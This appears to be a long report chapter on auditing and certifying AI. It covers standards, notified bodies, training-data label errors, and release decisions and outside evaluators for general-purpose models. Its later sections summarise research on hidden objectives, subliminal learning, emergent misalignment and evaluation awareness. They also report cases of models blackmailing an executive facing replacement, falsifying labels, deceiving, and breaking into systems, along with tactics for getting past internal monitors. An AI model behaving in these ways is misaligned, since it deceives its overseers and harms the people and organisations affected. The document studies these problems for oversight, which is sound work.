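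Secrecy about who took part in developing a standard is hard to justify when the standard has legal effect. Companies know best how their sensors fail, but other organisations have some say, though they can only comment. The draft of EN 18286 was open for comments for 12 weeks, and Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists 17 partner and liaison organisations that could respond, including the trade unions. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer body ANEC took part from the beginning. The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it, and the Ombudsman later wrote that the Commission's detailed response had clarified its role.

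Qualified assessors may be scarce too. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus lets bodies notified under certain other product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months before they obtain a designation under the AI Act. That designation specifies the kinds of AI a body may assess, such as systems that process images. Because machinery has left this scheme, its notified bodies don't need the designation. Their staff must have suitable knowledge and experience, but each member state decides whether staff experienced with saws and presses are also qualified to assess a neural network.

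### The PIP breast implants

Audits can miss a dangerous product, as they did at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and inspected the company repeatedly, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

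TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or visit manufacturers unannounced, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, including tests of product samples.

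The robot's manufacturer could choose full quality assurance, the procedure closest to the one PIP used. Type examination includes tests of a specimen, but afterwards only the manufacturer checks that the arms it sells match the specimen. An outsider could easily make that comparison for a neural network, because the Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify its safety software at any time. An inspector could buy an arm and compare its network with the approved version. This would show whether the network had been replaced, but only tests with people or realistic dummies could reveal that the approved network fails to detect a worker behind a box.

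## Auditing training data: what experiments have found

If a factory robot's network fails to detect a worker behind a box, its maker should check whether the training data contained any workers behind boxes. Auditors of training data look for such gaps, ideally before the robot goes on sale. They also look for wrong labels, test examples that also appear in the training set, data of unknown origin, and content that could teach unwanted behaviour. European aviation guidance and Article 10 of the EU AI Act require developers to control the quality of their data, but neither specifies how many examples are enough.

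### Counting the gaps

Suppose the braking function gets its distance from a camera, and the auditor lists six conditions that matter: distance, closing speed, road grip, light, weather and type of obstacle. With five values for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A set of 100,000 recordings averages 6.4 per combination, but most of the recordings fall into a few common combinations, as with the runway images.

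For a rough estimate, assume that each condition has one usual value, which occurs 80% of the time, and four unusual ones, which occur 5% of the time each. If the conditions vary independently, the recordings are spread like this:

| Unusual values | Combinations | Expected recordings of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26,214 |
| 1 | 24 | 1,638 |
| 2 | 240 | 102 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 0.4 |
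| 5 | 6,144 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.0016 |

About 12,700 combinations, or 81%, would have no recording. Cars would encounter them about 1.2% of the time, so a network that failed in every one could still be right almost 99% of the time. The team would need 64 million recordings to record each of the rarest combinations once on average.

A more realistic goal is to cover every pair of values, such as packed snow at dusk. There are only 375 pairs, and even the rarest would appear in about 250 recordings. Covering pairs is enough if each failure depends on only one or two conditions, but nobody can assume that of a neural network.

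Real conditions also aren't independent. Snow and low grip usually occur together, and heavy snow on a road with dry-asphalt grip hardly ever occurs, so the auditor has to distinguish impossible combinations from those missing from the data. If nobody lists school buses, the count won't show that they are missing.

### Copies and unknown origins

As in the runway example, copies of training images in the test set make a network look more accurate than it is. Suppose it misses 2% of pedestrians in new images but none in images it was trained on. If a quarter of the test images are copies, the measured miss rate drops to 1.5%. An auditor who has both sets can search for copies directly. Images taken seconds apart on the same drive are harder to match, so the auditor also needs records of when and where each was taken.

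Some auditors have only the finished model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) develops tests for whether particular documents, or any part of a collection, were in the training data. Such tests work because a language model often predicts text from its training data better than other text. A developer who keeps good records can answer this from those records, which should also name the sensors, the labellers and any other model that produced some of the data.

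### How many labels are wrong

By 2021, researchers had estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Newer studies have found higher rates in driving data.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find and drew a box around each, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. In a separate check, experts found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure is inflated, because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. A stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators clearly agreed on:

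| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong type of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

*Errors as a percentage of the original labels*

Software finds only some of these errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. People also overlook objects, and the new KITTI labels still omitted 11.6% of them.

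In the 2026 study, correcting the labels changed the scores of object detectors but mostly not their ranking. A researcher choosing between two detectors can therefore usually use the original labels, but a certifier needs the actual miss rate. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians are visible in a test set and the labels omit 1,000 of them, mostly small or half hidden. If a network misses 1% of the labelled pedestrians and half of the unlabelled ones, its measured miss rate is 1% but its true rate is 5.9%.

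Systematic errors are harder to notice. A rotating lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed moves about 3 metres in that time. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found that labellers had often drawn the box marking a vehicle where the laser hit it, rather than where the vehicle was at the label's timestamp. In two public datasets and one private one, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place.

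An error of that size is larger than the braking formula's 2-metre margin. A test that uses the same kind of labels won't reveal it, as with the paved shoulder in the runway labels. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 5.69% of the lidar points in the validation set of nuScenes, another driving dataset, are mislabelled.

### Searching for a hidden objective

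Auditors may also want to know whether training has given a model an objective its developers did not intend. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted an objective in a language model and tested whether auditors could find it.

Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this. The finished model wrote answers to suit the reward model even when this made them worse, and it also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

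Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*, only the three teams with this access found the objective.

The successful teams questioned the model, examined its internal activity and searched the training data. The data were especially useful because the planted documents described the flaws in plain language, so an auditor who searched for "reward model" could find them. Real training data will rarely explain an unwanted objective so clearly. Because the same three teams had both the data and the model's parameters, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what conversation alone can achieve.

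Human teams can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could make ten guesses per run. One of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58% of runs when it also had the best additional tool.

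The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger kind.

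None of the tools gave the agent the training data, but one recovered traces of it by making the model write the user's side of a conversation. When prompted this way, a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two such models with this tool, but rarely without it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead adds an "honest persona" that reviews the model's answers. On a model built for Anthropic's auditing game, the persona detected the cheating and named the flaw the model had exploited. When the researchers asked the same model to review itself without the persona, it detected none of the cheating.

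### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

The teams in Marks's experiment could find the objective in the data because it was written there. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, compared with 12% before training.

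van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with smaller models. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of answers. A control student, trained on numbers from an ordinary model, did so in 0.06%.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. But the teacher's bias affected students unevenly. Some students named the teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did, and a model called Ministral was hardly affected.

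The usual explanation depends on the shared starting point. Suppose training moves the teacher's parameters a distance *ε* in direction *u*. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student, which began at the same place, by a small step *δ*. As Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

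|*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ*·*u*)

where *δ*·*u* measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. If it goes even slightly that way and is short enough, the result is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. Its behaviour can then become more like the teacher's on subjects that have nothing to do with numbers.

The effect is much weaker if teacher and student start from different parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with control students. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median increase among those was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found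 no transfer between two unrelated families of models.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, and it usually faded when the test instructions differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, did find the effect when they trained all of the parameters.

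They also found that the signal is not always well hidden. In one family of models, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's numbers kept 40–92% of the effect. An auditor might notice unusual frequencies, but would need numbers from an unbiased model to compare them with.

A tendency to take certain actions can pass between models in the same way, which is more relevant to controllers. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model that tended to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a word for deletion. Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

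Some of that increase came from the training format, since students whose teacher had learned only reversible actions reached 6.9%. Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Most students still obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything.

An AI auditor then checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and removed only one, and the effect did not weaken. The filter also reduced task coverage. In one run, it discarded 84% of the teacher's plans and left examples for only 22 of 60 tasks.

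### Narrow data with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. An auditor who checked the code could have found the flaws, but would have been unlikely to predict this result.

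Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also produced it with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment, whereas insecure code took 75%. With ordinary human-written data, they saw the effect only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or training had made it slightly incoherent.

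The proposed explanation is that the model has already learned how various characters behave, and training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. When only 5% of the data were bad, internal activity linked to a "toxic persona" rose, but the model still passed every behavioural test. An auditor could therefore find signs of the problem in the model's internal activity before its answers change.

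Other researchers have found similar rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on bad medical advice and 34.5% after bad financial advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the rate varies from question to question.

It is less clear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery in *An Emergent Mirage*, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

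In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had put into the data. Deliberately planted faults can escape both data inspection and ordinary tests.

### From language models to cameras and brakes

Subliminal learning also occurs in small image networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra, untrained outputs. A student with the same starting parameters learns to reproduce only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Cloud's student saw no digits during training but recognised more than half of those it was tested on, while guessing would get a tenth right.

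Models that process both images and text are affected too, but less strongly. Hatami and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer pictures of pandas, then had it count coloured shapes and write numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked the panda in 40.4% of tests, compared with 30.5% for a control. Preferences for facial features, such as beards, transferred less, and most of those differences could have been due to chance. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that a preference passed on through numbers can change the pictures an image generator produces.

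A carmaker could create similar conditions by having a large network label its recordings and then training a smaller network for the car on those labels. If both networks started from the same parameters, the small one might pick up weaknesses that can't be seen in the labels, such as poor detection of people in wheelchairs. The size of this risk is unknown, because nobody appears to have tested it on a driving network and a preference for pandas is very different from a failure to detect someone.

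Carmakers can easily reduce the risk by starting the two networks from different parameters, which greatly weakened the effect in Tang's experiments. An auditor should therefore ask where the labels came from and which parameters each network started with.

Controllers trained by reward may need a similar check. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass to a language model through the scores another model gives its answers, though not in every case. If a learned judge scores a car's simulated driving, the judge's origin matters as well.

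Emergent misalignment is less likely to carry over. If Wang and colleagues are right, it occurs only in models that have learned about human characters from text, and a network that only turns images into distances has no such knowledge. Robots and cars that use a language model to choose actions might be vulnerable, because training on bad examples of one task could affect their behaviour in others.

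Most of these problems do not affect the small braking network, which was trained on recordings of human drivers. It has no teacher model, and a checker can compare its outputs with the formula on all 55 million rounded inputs, whatever the training data contained. For the camera network that supplies the distance, the auditor has to both audit its training data and test it on new, independently labelled images.

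## General-purpose AI models: release tests and outside reviewers

The language models in the auditing experiments are of a kind that has begun to control software and machines. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, learns from text, images and code. Developers can run it as an agent, choosing one action after another until it has finished a task. The model only produces text, but that text can operate a command line, a company's payment system or the software that runs a laboratory robot, so its errors can do damage.

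The methods from earlier cases fit general-purpose models badly. The runway network had 360 combinations of conditions to cover. Nobody can write such a list for a model that might correct a hospital's dosing spreadsheet or operate a pump, because its users decide what it is for after they get it. There is also no design code, because nobody knows which choices in training make a model safe. Boiler makers, by contrast, know how thick a wall must be for a given pressure.

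Release is also a less natural checkpoint for an AI model than for a car, because AI companies use new models internally first. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house.

### How a company decides on a release

Some tests measure what a model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

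Alignment tests look for behaviour the developer doesn't want, such as deceiving users or evading oversight. Testers usually invent a workplace and give the model a chance to misbehave. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

Companies then compare the results with thresholds they have written themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses one threshold for the automation of AI research and another for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. For misalignment, it relies on eight claims arranged like a safety case. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the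 remaining dangers. But it considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment existed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the tests meant to rule it out.

The company makes the final decision on release. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic reviews a model internally even before its own staff start using it. It can also change its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

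### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Behavioural tests can still stop a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

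This is one of the clearest cases of a developer giving up a release because of how a model behaved in tests. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, so it could also have decided the other way.

It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If developers change a model until it passes the tests it failed, they may have removed the deception or only the forms of it that the tests detect. The runway example had the same problem, because the best of 100 versions could look good by chance. New tests that nobody used during the repair would help to show whether the deception is gone.

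### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

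METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but for a different reason. They attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, according to a Japanese newspaper article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic used a benchmark of covert ability to estimate whether a model could get past the system that monitors its work inside the company. The reviewers considered the benchmark a poor proxy because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models later used in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted the description of severe misalignment that nobody knows about and that appears only in certain contexts, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. The reviewers thought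 these incidents cast doubt on that whole line of argument.

The confidential version contained past examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers rated two ways a model might sabotage safety research as more likely, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public text suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the passages it had withheld. They also wanted someone to attack the whole monitoring system to find gaps, and Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

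The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding as models improve. It also needs a credible upper limit on those abilities, which is becoming hard to establish. METR could not find one for Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon outscored the human comparison group and nearly reached the maximum score on a set of sabotage tests run by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't measure how much further its abilities go.

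METR raised a similar doubt about automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little sign of how close the estimate was to two.

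### What the reviewers may see and publish

METR did the October review under the old terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers, desks in the office and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that examines the inner workings of neural networks). The table compares these arrangements with RDW's role in approving Tesla's driver assistance.

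| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | RDW and Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal tools and systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | A scope agreed with each assessor | Tesla's data and documents, plus RDW's own road and track tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can't forbid it | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay | RDW decides, within limits set by trade secrets |
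| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in categories fixed in advance, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Tesla asked RDW to keep its data secret |
| Power over a release | None | None announced | Must approve before sale |

Anthropic has three levels for outside evaluators, and METR is at the highest. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator may see and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Both METR and the middle-level evaluators may comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

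That right matters because redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check the reasoning.

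Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much evidence as possible. Outsiders could then form their own views, rival companies could copy what works, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

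### How independent are they?

Unlike the certifiers who audited Waymo, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. AI companies do give it free access and computing credits. Other evaluators depend more on the companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or governments, though neither arrangement exists yet.

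In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

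METR's criticism of the August report shows that it can be blunt despite these ties. Its lack of authority is a harder problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. If METR's team concluded that a new model was dangerous, METR could publish that view and Anthropic would face the reaction, but Anthropic could still release the model. The Boeing employees who signed off designs for the FAA had the opposite combination, with legal authority but a salary from the company they were checking.

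An earlier case shows how little a release depends on an outside reviewer's verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo declined because the model so often recognised that it was being tested that the results would have meant little. Apollo had not found serious misbehaviour in its early tests.

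### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently, which a wing in a test rig can't do. A similar problem arose in emissions testing when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory procedure and reduce their emissions only then. Investigators exposed the fraud in 2015 by measuring cars on the road. A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training data describe AI tests and its developers reward good behaviour in situations that resemble those tests.

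Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* puts Apollo Research's 2025 figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58% of scenarios. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen by May 2026. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned tests far more often, and in one case greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

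Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and the results were published in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test, so the low falsification rate may not reflect how it behaves outside tests.

Suppose that Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of them. If the measured rate is *m*, its rate in situations that it takes for real is

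*m*/(1 − *a*)

With *m* at 0.17% and *a* at 51%, this is 0.35%, still about a hundredth of the older model's rate, so the awareness that Astra put into words can't account for the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If Astra silently recognised 99.5% of the tests, its rate in real use could be as high as 34%. Nobody knows the true share, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

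Other experiments measured how models' behaviour changes when they think they are being tested. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it, and gave it compromising information about an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the belief caused the difference. Apollo and OpenAI came closer to a causal test the same year by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. When they removed remarks about being tested, covert misbehaviour became more common.

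A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a pass as evidence much more than a failure. A model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test would have passed OpenAI's, so the results for GPT-6.1 Astra are hard to dismiss on these grounds. But a model might also misbehave because it thinks the situation is not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

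### Three ways to get around evaluation awareness

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual work with the private details removed. The scenario has to stay convincing over hundreds of steps, since one implausible file name or overly convenient temptation can reveal that it is a test. This becomes harder as models improve. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

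Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so its good results had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. But a model with some of its activity suppressed differs somewhat from the one customers will use, and researchers can't be sure they have found every relevant pattern. Auditors use related tools to look for hidden objectives.

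The third approach is to watch what models do in actual use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and suspected that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment tests for Opus 4.6. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it became available only after the public had been exposed to whatever risk the model posed.

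Monitoring also misses incidents. After the first break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for METR and which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. A model did most of the reading, so the result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

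In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI.

### What the law requires

No technical standard prescribes how a general-purpose model must behave before release. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but this is a process standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company that meets it can still release a deceptive model.

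Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who follow it define for themselves which risks are acceptable, use outside evaluators in most cases, and send the European Commission a report on each model by the time they release it.

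California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model that includes how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but no approval procedure backs the pledge.

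Under both laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model already on the market.
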